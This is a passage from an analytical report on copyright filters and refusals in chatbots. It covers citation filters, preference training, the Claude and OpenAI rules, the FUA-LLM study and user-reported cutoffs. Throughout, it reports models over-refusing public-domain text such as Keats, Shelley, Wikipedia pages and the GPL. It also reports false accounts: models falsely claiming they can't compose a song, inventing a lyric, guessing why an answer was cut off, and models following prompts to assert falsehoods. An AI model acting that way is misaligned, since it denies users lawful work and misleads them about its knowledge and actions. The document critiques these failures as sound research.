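| Annotate, with no notice in the app | That the code matches a public file, with a link and the licence | How to convert the dates, but not that the code already exists elsewhere |
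| Annotate and cite | The same as in the row above | How to convert the dates, where the code also appears, and the licence there |

Blocking is hard to justify in this case, because the licence allows the reader to use the code. But annotating the match without telling the reader is arguably worse for honesty. The reader might publish the function as original work and leave out the copyright notice, even though the developer's software had the information needed to prevent this. Citing the source avoids both problems, and the developer can do it without further data from Microsoft.

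If the match were a song verse, Microsoft's annotation would show only that the text matched something. The app could warn the reader, but it would have to identify the song another way. It would also no longer be covered against copyright claims if it showed the verse.

### Is citation a good alternative to withholding?

Citation gives readers both the text and a way to find out where else it appears, which neither a refusal nor an unmarked copy does. It also lets them decide what to do with the match. GitHub points out that programmers can use a reference to credit others' work, learn from it, or adopt an existing software library instead of writing their own.

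However, a citation shows only that matching code exists in a public repository, not that the model learned it there. The filter compares suggestions with an index of public repositories, whereas the 2021 experiment compared them with Copilot's actual training data. GitHub found that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. Listing them all is more honest than giving a single link, but it may leave the reader unsure whom to credit.

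The most popular source may not be the original one either. GitHub cites research finding that up to 11% of Java repositories may contain code resembling answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, mostly without credit. A reader who follows a citation to one of these copies could obey a licence that the original author never chose. The matched text may also come from the user. When Halas asked Gemini to translate or modify material from his own website, Gemini cited that website.

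Salva makes the opposite mistake when he writes that Copilot's suggestions are "never copy-pasted from a repository" and treats matches as coincidences. Coincidence is a poor explanation for the 41 recitations, given how often each had appeared in the training data. Although the model generates its suggestions token by token, the engineer who found the recitations concluded that it can quote code verbatim. Labeling a match "copied from" or "coincidental match" goes beyond what the filter can establish, but "this code also appears in these repositories" would be accurate whatever the cause.

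The absence of a citation is even weaker evidence. Copilot's filter doesn't search private repositories or code outside GitHub, and its referencing feature doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has changed. Microsoft's text check covers a few types of English text. A comparison with an index can show only that the filter found no long enough match in the texts it searched. It can't ensure originality, although Microsoft says that a writing platform using its check "ensures that all generated content is original".

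Citation also doesn't give anyone permission to copy. It suits code because many public licences allow reuse on conditions that a reader can follow. It would suit public-domain text even better, since copyright gives no reason to withhold a Victorian poem and a source would let the reader check the wording. A verse from a recent song may infringe just as much with credit as without it. A cautious company would probably offer at most a short quotation with a link to a licensed lyrics page.

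### Missing error rates

To judge whether these filters block too much or too little, we would need to know how often they flag lawful or original text and how often they miss a copy. GitHub's figure of under 1% gives neither rate, because it counts matches without separating correct ones from mistaken ones. If a filter flags 10 suggestions out of 1,000, all 10 could be routine code, and the other 990 could include 20 real copies. The 2021 experiment included a check of what its software had flagged, but not of a sample of what it had passed. Sherry_Shao's announcement of the text check gives no error rates.

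Microsoft's customers may have better figures, since they must test their products to keep Microsoft's protection against copyright claims. But they have to give Microsoft the results only if someone makes a claim, and the required tests check for copied text that gets past the filter. A customer could meet every condition without counting the lawful answers its filter blocked.

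## Published rules and training for refusals by the model

The filters described so far check an answer after the model generates it. Companies also use further training and system prompt instructions to try to make the model itself decline. The model then writes its own refusal, so the training and instructions also affect what users learn about why it refused.

### How a model learns to decline

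After its first training on a large body of text, a model tends to continue whatever text it receives. Companies then train it on demonstrations, which pair sample requests with good answers. Some of these answers are refusals. If the request is for the second verse of a recent song, the answer might be, "I can't share those lyrics because they're under copyright, but I can tell you what the verse is about."

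Preference training usually follows. The company collects two answers to the same request, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t*, used a common version called direct preference optimisation to train a model on fair use. They give a simplified form of its score:

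score = P(preferred)^β / (P(preferred)^β + P(rejected)^β)

P is the probability the model assigns to a whole answer, and β controls how strongly the difference between the two answers affects the score. Suppose β is 1, the refusal is the preferred answer, and the model is three times as likely to recite the verse as to refuse. The score is then 0.25, and training adjusts the weights to bring it closer to 1. The full method also compares both probabilities with those of the model before preference training, which limits how far training changes the model.

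An instruction in the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can add or remove it in a day. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio, and built filters to block music. During an early trial of the voice mode, it also instructed the model not to sing at all. That instruction was easy to follow, but it also ruled out public-domain songs.

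### How refusals spread to permissible requests

If every lyrics request in the training data concerned a recent song and the preferred answer were always a refusal, the model could learn to decline either protected lyrics or any request for exact words. Both rules fit the data equally well, but the second is easier to learn because it doesn't require knowing how old a text is. A model trained this way may refuse to recite a Keats ode. One remedy is to add examples in which the preferred answer is the full text of an old poem rather than a refusal, although the model could still make mistakes on poems it knows little about.

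Preference training can also reward false statements. A rater can see whether an answer contains lyrics, but not whether the model has memorised them. If the rater checks only for copying, a false "I don't know the words to that song" will be rated as highly as an open refusal on copyright grounds. Raters might even prefer the false answer if it sounds friendlier.

The choice between "I can't" and "I won't" raises a milder version of the same problem. When raters prefer a refusal beginning "I can't" to a recited verse, training makes the whole refusal more likely, including the word "can't". Raters who compare the two wordings may well prefer "can't", because "won't" sounds stubborn. "I can't" often means "I'm not allowed to" in ordinary speech, so the sentence isn't necessarily false, but a user could easily take it to mean that the model doesn't know the words. Adding "because they're under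 copyright" removes most of the ambiguity.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec's first draft included a rule to respect creators and their intellectual property rights "while striving to be helpful to users", and gave two examples, a request for song lyrics and a request for the text of a paywalled article. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objected that these cases seem to differ in important ways. thezvi's later review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the same rule among those at platform level, which developers and users can't override.

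According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, one section of the Model Spec is meant to cover every reason OpenAI intends its models to refuse. Outsiders can use this to identify mistaken refusals. For example, a model that refuses to recite a Keats ode on copyright grounds fails OpenAI's own standard, because Keats died in 1821 and nobody holds the rights.

Since its February 2025 version, the Model Spec has also included a default honesty rule that models should not mislead users by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. It also calls for models to be forthright about their own knowledge and capabilities. A false denial breaks the honesty rule even when it protects a songwriter's copyright.

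Anthropic sets a similar standard in its constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements. Claude may decline without giving a reason, but it should say that it is declining and shouldn't present a weaker answer as its best effort. On copyright, Anthropic asks Claude to respect creators' rights while recognising that analysis, brief quotation and parody are often legitimate.

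Both documents allow a model to withhold a verse without misleading anyone. It is enough to say "I won't reproduce these lyrics because they're under copyright," as long as that is true. Anthropic's more detailed instructions are harder to reconcile with the constitution, mainly because they allow so little brief quotation.

### The lyrics rule in Claude's system prompt

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps on pages that it translates into several languages, leaving the prompts themselves in English. The first prompt for Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June 2026, has no rule about quoting protected text (Anthropic, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The 1 September prompt for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, includes a long rule on the subject (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

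The rule forbids Claude to quote extracts of any length from songs, poems, books or articles. The ban covers a chorus, a last line and even a melody written out note by note. It also covers lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. Under the rule, Claude should offer to describe or analyse the work instead. Once it has declined, it should keep declining narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation.

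Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. Anthropic's examples are a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the Italian words of a Puccini aria. Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the publication date, whatever the user says, and must decline if it is unsure.

Willison (2026) noted the change a day later in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. He doubted it was a coincidence, because news had broken within days of the change that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over lyrics. The timing makes a connection plausible, though Anthropic had been defending the Concord lyrics case since 2023 without publishing such a rule for Fable 5.

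In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the versions dated 30 October and 9 November have no lyrics rule. They tell Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", which one verse of a pop song seems unlikely to do.

Opus 5 may still have restrictions on lyrics despite the missing rule. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of each current model's prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The court order in the Concord case requires consistent guardrails on new models, so Anthropic may be relying on training, a filter or an unpublished instruction. Prompt updates for the apps don't apply to the API, which developers use to build their own products on Claude.

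Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes a leaked prompt that appears to be the full one for Fable 5. It includes a strict copyright section that is absent from the version Anthropic published in June.

| Prompt | Status | Rule on protected text |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Published | None |
| Fable 5, longer version | Leaked | Quotations under 15 words from any source; no lyrics, poems or full paragraphs |
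| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Published | No lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part; lyrics and poems from before 1929 allowed |
| Opus 5, October and November 2026 | Published | None |

By 9 November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, so the September rule may no longer be the current one.

### What useful work the rule blocks

The September rule has no exception for short quotations, so a critic who wants to discuss one line of a song can't get that line from Claude. By contrast, Microsoft's guide for its text filter allows relevant excerpts of up to 11 words. The leaked Fable 5 rule is less strict for books and articles, allowing a short quotation from each source.

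The persistence rule makes this worse. Suppose a user asks for a whole verse, is refused, and then asks for only the six words they need to quote in a review. The second request is much more likely to be lawful, but Claude is supposed to treat it as another version of the first. Anthropic presumably wants to stop users from collecting a song piece by piece, but a user who accepts the refusal and asks for less gets the same answer as one who keeps asking in the hope that the model will eventually comply.

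The date limit also does not match US law. Lyrics and poems published in 1929 entered the public domain in the United States in January 2025, and those from 1930 followed a year later. Under the rule, Claude should therefore refuse to reproduce the words of "Singin' in the Rain", a 1929 song that any American may copy. The exemption also mentions only lyrics and poems, so the rule, read literally, forbids reproducing a paragraph from *Pride and Prejudice*. This may be an oversight, because Anthropic expressly allows Claude to draw public-domain works.

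The rule can err in the other direction outside the United States. Giovacchino Forzano, who wrote the Italian words of Puccini's "O mio babbino caro", died in 1970. Italian copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so his words remain protected there until the end of 2040, even though the opera dates from 1918. Anthropic's example of a safe request is therefore unsafe for some users if they choose that aria.

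thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, suspects that repeated copyright warnings cost more than Anthropic realises and calls the current methods overkill. He offers this as a guess. A small cost per conversation is plausible, since the model must apply the warnings even when a user wants help with an unrelated task, but nobody can judge its size from the text of a prompt.

### Reminders and leaked instructions

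Anthropic can also add instructions during a conversation. Its published prompts list six reminders that it may send to Claude "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". One is called ip_reminder, which almost certainly refers to intellectual property. Anthropic doesn't publish the reminder's text or the conditions that trigger it.

Anthropic says it appends another of these reminders, for long conversations, to the user's message. If it delivers the copyright reminder the same way, the user's turn will contain text the user didn't write. Claude could then thank the user for raising copyright, or blame them for a restriction that Anthropic added. The prompts warn Claude that text attributed to Anthropic in the user's turn might be fake. This warning helps against forged reminders but could also make it harder for Claude to describe a real one accurately.

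In one conversation, Claude was fairly open about its unpublished instructions. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive chats, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. Claude described the tool's rules and explained that they came from additional instructions outside the published prompt. Claude might be less forthcoming about copyright, since this was a single exchange about a different topic, but it shows that a model can have unpublished instructions without denying them.

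Leaked tool instructions for Claude 4 include a rule that Claude must never apologise for or admit to copyright infringement, on the grounds that it is not a lawyer. Anthropic had left these instructions out of its published prompts, so the rule is known only from the leak, which Willison (2025) discusses in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*.

This instruction is reasonable if it only stops a chatbot from declaring that it has infringed copyright. Whether a quotation infringes depends on fair use and perhaps on a licence, so a chatbot that confidently said it had infringed could be wrong. But a user may want to know something simpler, such as whether a paragraph comes from a published novel, and Claude can answer that without taking a position on the law. An instruction never to "admit" anything might lead it to avoid the factual question too, and a student who then submitted the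 paragraph as original writing could face a plagiarism charge.

### Where the rules can make a model misleading

Anthropic's published lyrics rule doesn't require Claude to lie, and it contains no instruction to deny knowing a song, invent a technical fault or hide the rule's existence. Difficulties arise when Claude has to explain its decision.

If a user asks for a poem from an obscure magazine and Claude can't date it, the rule requires Claude to decline. An accurate explanation would be "I'm not sure when this was published, so I won't reproduce it." If Claude instead says that the poem is under copyright, it presents a legal claim it is unsure of as fact, and the user may abandon a lawful project as a result. Having Claude disregard what the user says about the date increases this risk, because even a librarian who has the original magazine can't correct the mistake.

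Anthropic's sample answers also affect how Claude words its refusals. The Fable 5.1 prompt extends the copyright rule to drawings and includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the sample reply, Claude says, "That's Sonic, so I can't put him on the banner", and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the same request and received almost exactly that reply, including the axolotl. Claude can draw a blue hedgehog, so "can't" here means "am not allowed to". Few people will be confused when the request is for a drawing, but a user who asks for lyrics and reads the same word could reasonably conclude that Claude doesn't know them.

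For drawings, Anthropic also limits Claude's explanation. Claude should name the character once and move on, without listing the features it is leaving out. This makes refusals vaguer, but the user still learns which work caused the problem. The rule also promotes honesty by barring Claude from describing a drawing as original if it includes a known character.

If a user asks, "Did you learn this song from a pirated website?", Claude has no reliable way to know. The Fable 5.1 prompt instructs Claude to say when it can't verify a specific fact, and to admit ignorance when it has no real basis for an answer. Neither sentence appears in the June prompt for Fable 5. If Claude follows them, it should neither confirm nor deny that a particular lyric site was in its training data. A confident denial would be a guess, though it would suit Anthropic in court.

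Companies that build products on Claude may also give it instructions that directly conflict with honesty. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model was "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it was more likely to follow system prompt instructions to assert claims it knew were false. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with additional safety measures. If a lyrics app told the model to blame every refusal on a server error, the model might comply more often than an earlier Claude would. This is an inference, since Anthropic's finding wasn't specific to copyright, but it makes the exact wording of developers' prompts more important.

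### Training a model to offer something else

Sharma and colleagues tried to make refusals more helpful by training a model, FUA-LLM (Fair Use Aligned Language Model), to offer a lawful alternative. When a user asks for a passage, the model is meant to summarise it, give context or point to a public-domain work. The researchers worked with ten intellectual-property lawyers and built two sets of training data.

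The first dataset contains 252 US court cases from the Copyright Office's Fair Use Index. Sharma and colleagues used these to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on legal reasoning about fair use. The second dataset contains 9,000 requests in nine risky categories, including exact excerpts, translations, fan fiction, alternative endings and copies of software. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini generated the requests, and lawyers checked them.

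Each request has two answers, making 18,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues say in their introduction that lawyers crafted the preferred answers. But when they describe their method, they say that the model trained on court cases wrote one answer, an ordinary Qwen model wrote the other, and the lawyers judged the pair. Split among ten lawyers, that is 900 pairs each, or more if they checked each other's work. The final step was preference training on these judgements.

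The full system sends only some requests to the fair-use model and the rest to an ordinary model. One program flags requests that may involve a protected work, and another searches the web for the work's copyright status. The search slows flagged requests, but it addresses a weakness of Claude's rule, which relies on the model's own knowledge of dates.

To compare methods, Sharma and colleagues combined helpfulness (H) and safety (S) in a single score, the Compliance-Aware Harmonic Mean, or CAH. Both run from 0 to 1, and S is 1 minus the estimated risk of infringement:

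CAH = (1 + β²)HS / (β²S + H)

With β set to 1, a copied verse (H = 0.9, S = 0.1) and an unhelpful refusal (H = 0.1, S = 0.9) both score 0.18, while a useful summary (H = 0.8, S = 0.9) scores 0.85. A method must do reasonably well on both H and S to score highly, so this is a better measure than a refusal rate.

The team tested FUA-LLM against untreated models, a simple instruction and two existing methods, MemFree and SHIELD. MemFree blocks matching n-grams as the model writes, and SHIELD detects requests for protected text and makes the model refuse. The table gives the range across versions built on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma and Qwen. Overlap is the longest sequence shared with the protected text in the same order, with gaps allowed.

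| Method | Average overlap | CAH |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 6.5–7.2 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Simple instruction | 3.9–5.6 | 0.03–0.10 |
| MemFree | 3.0–3.4 | 0.28–0.35 |
| SHIELD | 1.6–2.1 | 0.19–0.22 |
| FUA-LLM | 2.5–3.3 | 0.76–0.83 |

FUA-LLM copied about as little as MemFree and received a much higher combined score. SHIELD copied least, but its refusals were less useful. In one example, a user asked for the opening of a *Harry Potter* novel, and SHIELD's refusal named *A Brief History of Time* as the protected book.

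The advantage was largest for requests that don't involve exact copying. On software, FUA-LLM scored 0.76–0.80 and MemFree 0.05–0.09. This is unsurprising, since a filter that compares strings finds few matches when someone asks for a program that behaves like an existing one. The test provides less evidence about recitation. If the overlap figures count words or tokens, even the untreated models' output shared only about seven with the original on average, far below the 50-token standard for memorisation.

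The scores also depend heavily on the judges. A person or another language model can rate helpfulness, and a classifier estimates the risk of infringement. Neither score requires checking whether an answer is true. Ten copyright experts separately gave FUA-LLM an average rating of 8.1 out of 10. Their lowest average was 7.5, for requests for exact excerpts. Sharma and colleagues give no matching ratings for the other methods, so the experts' ratings can't show that they preferred FUA-LLM. If the experts were the same ten lawyers who had helped build the training data, they were also rating the model against standards they had helped set.

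Some of the sample answers are useful. For example, when a student asked for a monologue from August Wilson's play *Fences*, the model explained its themes and suggested a library copy. But other samples contain errors that a measure of honesty should catch.

One user asked for the first stanza of Shelley's "Ode to the West Wind" for an essay. The model refused, saying that the poem "enjoys strong copyright protection", although Shelley published it in 1820 and it is in the public domain. It then suggested looking for a public-domain version, if there was one. One would expect training on 9,000 risky requests to make the model refuse some harmless ones too. The web search should have kept this request from reaching the fair-use model, so either the team didn't use the search for this example or it failed.

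Another user wanted to quote the chorus of Adele's "Someone Like You" in a letter to a friend. The model declined to quote it on copyright grounds, then drafted a letter with a line that it attributed to the chorus but that isn't in the song. A judge looking for copied lyrics would find none, but the user would send the friend a fabricated quotation.

A third request was for an original song with the themes and structure of Katy Perry's "Roar". The model said it could not compose one, then wrote a verse, chorus, bridge and outro. Its claim was plainly false, although the user got a song.

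All the test requests came from the same nine risky categories as the training data. Sharma and colleagues can therefore show that their model handles such requests more helpfully than one that simply refuses, but they did not measure how often it withholds a poem that anyone may copy.

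## User reports and audits of deployed systems

Tests on chosen requests can't show how often commercial chatbots withhold text that anyone may legally copy. Some user complaints describe in detail what happened when a filter or refusal interfered with a response, but they don't show how often this happens either, because people rarely post about answers that arrive intact. Companies also don't publish the texts their filters look for, so users and journalists have to infer why a response was withheld.

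### The Litany Against Fear

In June 2023, users found that ChatGPT would start reciting the "Litany Against Fear", a short passage from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), but stop before the end. When users pointed this out, ChatGPT acknowledged that it kept stopping and agreed that it had no good reason to, but it stopped again when it retried.

Some users suspected a glitch token, a string that certain models can't repeat because of a quirk in how they learned it. A record from OpenAI's API suggested that a filter was the cause instead. On 22 June, a user wrongly stated in a system prompt to GPT-3.5 that the Litany was not under copyright and asked the model to recite it. The model wrote that it would, repeated that the Litany was not copyrighted, and produced the first word, "I". The text ended there, and the API gave the stop reason as "content_filter".

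The same user also asked the model whether the Litany was under copyright. This time it said yes, declined to recite the passage and suggested an authorised edition. In its first answer, it had falsely said the text was free to copy, and only a one-word fragment had followed. The system prompt had therefore changed what the model said about copyright and whether it tried to recite, but had no effect on the filter.

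The code "content_filter" doesn't identify the rule that stopped the answer, and companies also use it for violent or hateful text. But users' other tests suggest that copyright was the cause. ChatGPT also stopped partway through *The Great Gatsby* (1925), which had entered the US public domain in 2021. The filter didn't stop the model from reciting works from 1922, although the model sometimes wrongly described them as protected.

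One user guessed that the filter relied on a list of protected works compiled before 2019. That would explain the pattern, because until the end of 2018 the US public domain included books from 1922 but not those from 1923 or later. If the guess is right, the filter blocked *Gatsby* because its list was out of date. Updating the list would fix that error but not the model's mistaken refusals of older works.

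### A passage the user had supplied

In January 2024, a developer pasted a passage from Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) into a request and asked GPT-4 to format it. The output almost always stopped at the words "everyone you've", about a third of the way through. *Sagan's Blue Dot bug*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the problem came up while the developer was processing a large number of audio transcripts, in which one speaker had quoted Sagan.

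ChatGPT's web version stopped at roughly the same place and showed a policy violation message. The API returned the shortened text without an error message, and the developer said this silent truncation was very easy to miss. Anyone who read the transcript would have assumed the speaker stopped mid-sentence or the recording was faulty.

The developer suspected a filter against repetitive output, because the text was cut off during a run of similar phrases. Another participant's tests with a GPT-3.5 model make this unlikely. One answer stopped before the repetition began and another continued well past it, both with the stop reason "content_filter". The participant also noticed that the text arrived a sentence at a time, as it would if software were checking each chunk before releasing it.

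The API may therefore have reported the cut in its stop-reason field, which is separate from the text. The developer's sample program printed only the text. A more careful program would have checked both, but someone who asks for formatting has little reason to expect missing words. OpenAI could have made the loss much harder to overlook by returning an error.

Forum users disagreed about whether this was a bug. One considered it correct behaviour because Sagan's words are protected by copyright, and linked it to the lawsuit The New York Times had just filed. Another accepted such a filter in ChatGPT but wanted developers to have the option to switch it off in the API in exchange for giving up OpenAI's cover for copyright claims.

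The developer's complaint seems justified. Withholding a passage from someone who just supplied it does little for Sagan's estate, and it damages the transcript. However, a filter that looks only at the answer can't tell whether the model copied the words from the user's message or reproduced them from memory.

### "Flower of Scotland"

The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT takes on unexpected role of cultural gatekeeper* describes a similar problem with Scotland's unofficial anthem. The Scottish Sun found that ChatGPT stopped within the first two lines and warned that further content might violate its terms of use or policies. The Decoder got the same result.

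When The Decoder asked for an explanation, ChatGPT stressed that the anthem wasn't problematic. It then suggested copyright, inappropriate content, misinformation, and political or historical sensitivity as possible violations. When asked whether the lyrics were offensive, it began to explain that they reflect old conflicts between Scotland and England, but the answer broke off again. OpenAI had not replied to the Scottish Sun when The Decoder published its article.

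The Decoder called this apparent censorship but said it might be a technical glitch. Copyright is a more likely cause. Roy Williamson, who wrote the song in the 1960s, died in 1990, so it remains protected in Britain until the end of 2060. But a Scottish football fan who saw only a policy warning could easily conclude that OpenAI objected to the song's politics.

The records of the three cases differ in completeness:

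| Text | What the API recorded | What the reader saw | What the model said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litany Against Fear | "content_filter" | The beginning of the passage, then nothing | That the text was not copyrighted, as its prompt had claimed; in other chats, that it had no good reason to stop |
| *Pale Blue Dot* passage | "content_filter", in another user's test | Part of the passage; a policy complaint in the web version only | No explanation reported |
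| "Flower of Scotland" | No record reported | Less than two full lines, then a policy warning | That the song was unproblematic, followed by several guesses |

### Why the model guesses

ChatGPT's statement that it had no good reason to stop was probably close to the truth, even though its next answer stopped too, because the filter, not the model, had stopped the answer.

The problem arises when the user asks, "Why did you stop?", which implies that the model chose to stop. Without a record that its output was cut off, the model gives a likely explanation, such as copyright or harmful content, the usual reasons a chatbot declines a request.

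ChatGPT's list of guesses about "Flower of Scotland" fits this account. Copyright was on the list and was probably correct, but the user had no way to pick it out from the others. A specific wrong answer would have been worse, because the user would have had less reason to doubt it.

Glitch tokens offer a comparison that doesn't involve copyright. When ChatGPT failed to repeat one, it sometimes said that the word was offensive, that it couldn't see the text, or that a technical fault had occurred. The model's tendency to supply a reason therefore doesn't depend on an instruction to hide a copyright filter. When an answer is cut off, an accurate reply would be "I can't tell why my answer was cut off, but a filter may have stopped it." Companies could train models to say this, or pass the stop reason back to the model so it can give the actual cause.

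### An audit of repeated Wikipedia pages

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence. It introduces AI Watchman, a system that sends the same requests to several models about every two weeks and records refusals. The study covered moderation in general, but some of the refusals cited copyright.

The researchers chose 421 social issues, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and found 3,121 relevant English Wikipedia pages. They put "repeat after me:" in front of each page's text and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also sent the DeepSeek model Chinese translations. They used fixed versions of the pages so that later edits could not affect the results.

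The models had the full text in context, as GPT-4 did with the Sagan passage, so the audit didn't test memorisation. Wikipedia's licence also lets anyone reproduce its pages with attribution, so a model might reasonably have added a credit line but had little reason to refuse on copyright grounds.

To count refusals, Dai and colleagues read each model's first set of answers and listed phrases such as "I cannot repeat". Their software then marked any answer containing one of these phrases. From mid-August 2025, if a model complained about length, they tried again with only the first 19,000 characters, roughly the median page length, and counted the answer as a refusal if the model still declined.

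GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests overall and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The GPT-4.1 figure is only a rough guide, since its rate rose from 3.6% on 18 August to 5.1% on 1 September. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2% over a similar period.

Dai and colleagues say that the GPT models "occasionally" cited copyright, sometimes together with another reason. In one example, the model declined to repeat a page "due to its length and copyright policies". They give no separate rate for refusals that cited copyright, but it can't be higher than the overall refusal rate, which was about one request in 20 for GPT-4.1 and one in 80 for GPT-5. It is probably much lower, because the models also objected to offensive stereotypes, unverified claims and possible defamation.

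These refusals are a small but clear case of a model citing copyright to withhold text that the user was free to copy. They may become a larger share of refusals in newer models. Dai and colleagues found that legal objections, which include copyright and defamation, were far more common in GPT-5's refusals than in the older model's.

The reasons GPT-4.1 gave for refusing were often doubtful. It cited length in about 70% of its refusals. It declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China because of its "extraordinary length and complexity". The page was longer than 97% of the others, but the data included more than 380 cases where GPT-4.1 had repeated a longer one. It also refused some pages again after they were shortened, still citing length. A user who believed the explanation could waste time shortening a text that the model would refuse anyway.

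### Refusals that the audit did not count

Models also failed to repeat pages in ways other than open refusal. Some answers summarised the page or left out parts of it. In others, the model agreed to repeat the whole text but stopped partway and asked whether to continue. DeepSeek answered a request to repeat a text about Taiwan by stating that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China".

Dai and colleagues analysed these answers separately and left them out of the refusal rates. They consider all such strategies deceptive. That label seems too harsh for an answer that stops and says so, since the user knows text is missing. It fits DeepSeek's answer much better, because a reader who didn't check the original could mistake the substitute for a faithful copy.

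A follow-up test shows that the main count can miss failures to comply. The team made 100 requests for GPT-4.1 to repeat the page "Abortion". The model openly refused 88 times and failed to comply in less obvious ways the other 12. The main count would have recorded an 88% refusal rate, even though the model never repeated the page. In the same test, GPT-4.1 refused 75 times to repeat the page "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused in the scheduled runs.

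GPT-5's lower refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that it complied more often. OpenAI has been moving its models away from flat refusals towards partial or reworded answers, which the phrase lists would often miss. The lists could also miss answers cut off by an output filter, because Dai and colleagues included "content_filter" among the phrases for DeepSeek but not for either GPT model. An answer that broke off like the Sagan passage would probably have counted as a success.

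The variation between attempts also helps explain complaints such as *Account guardrails are blocking OPEN-DOMAIN text ((urgent))*, from OpenAI's forum. Its writer asked for a chant several times and got refusals with contradictory reasons. A person in another country then sent the same prompt and received the full text within minutes. The writer concluded that OpenAI was restricting the account, but chance is a simpler explanation, given how often GPT-4.1 changed its answer to an identical request. The writer was probably also wrong to call the chant "open-domain", since it comes from a commercial game and copyright can still protect text that many websites reproduce.

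Repeating each request many times would give better estimates, but it is expensive. Dai and colleagues put the cost of weekly runs for a year at $11,180 to $14,300, and warned that repeating requests enough to measure the variation could multiply that a hundredfold. Researchers also can't put off the tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, points out that chatbots change often and that researchers can't recover the answers an earlier version would have given. For example, they can no longer ask the June 2023 version of ChatGPT to recite the Litany.

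### Software licences and users' own documents

More recent complaints show that output filters were still interrupting ordinary work in 2026. Many involve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the text of software licences. In September 2025, mccoyb reported in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license* that the assistant failed to download the GPL, a widely used free-software licence, and then tried to write it from memory. The attempt ended with the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy".

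Blocking software licences is unfortunate. The GPL's publisher allows anyone to copy it word for word but not to change it, so a programmer needs the exact text. Rewording the licence to satisfy a filter would be worse than returning an error.

The error message also left users unclear about its source. In January 2026, Chris_Drake complained in *How to turn this off?* that the error kept interrupting work in Cursor, a code editor that can use Claude, and attached a licence file as an example. Cursor's support staff first attributed the error to Claude's safety filters, while Chris_Drake suspected a network block that Cursor had added. Staff later confirmed that the error came directly from Anthropic, and said they knew of no other users who had encountered it unexpectedly.

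Four months later, freedomben's *Tell HN* described the same error with another free-software licence, the AGPL. The error had appeared four times across three projects. freedomben wrote that Claude had "refused" and had said the licence violated its content policy, and worried that Claude might one day decline to work on any software under the AGPL. But the quoted message was an API error, not an answer from Claude.

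Anthropic gives a better explanation in its help article *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, which says that these blocks do not reflect a judgement about whether the content is proper. They generally come from efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, and they can affect people who did not intend to reproduce any. If the error message had included this, freedomben would have had much less reason to suspect hostility to the licence. A message such as "Output blocked because it closely matches existing text" would be short enough to fit.

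Google's users have reported similar interruptions since at least 2024, under the stop reason RECITATION. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee reported that many requests had begun to fail after Gemini had extracted content from about 24,000 PDF files, 3,000 of them the day before. The documents were freely available on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, and Gemini cited a patent application as the source of the match. Martin_Phee had not changed the prompt in a long time, so the cause was probably either a change at Google or something in the new batch of documents, but nobody outside the company could tell which.

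Other users got the same code when working with recordings or their own files. *Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio* describes a recording that Gemini repeatedly failed to transcribe after handling many others. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, a user who wanted summaries of personal documents often got a shortened answer or none, and wasn't sure what "recitation" meant.

The legal app described in *finishReason* had this problem with contracts, leases and court reports that its users had uploaded. In one case, the request contained about 256,000 tokens and the answer stopped after 347. Google told the developer that the answer "may contain material that resembles existing copyrighted works". This message was cautious and reasonably clear, but it didn't reach the app's users. Leases and contracts reuse a lot of standard wording, so a match with some other document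 is not surprising and is poor evidence that anyone is copying a protected work.

The problem also occurred in a newer Gemini model. *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* includes a log from 18 June 2026 in which the model returned no text, with RECITATION as the reason. There is less evidence about OpenAI's filter in 2026. The refusals in the complaint about the chant varied, so they look more like the model's own answers than output cut off by a filter.

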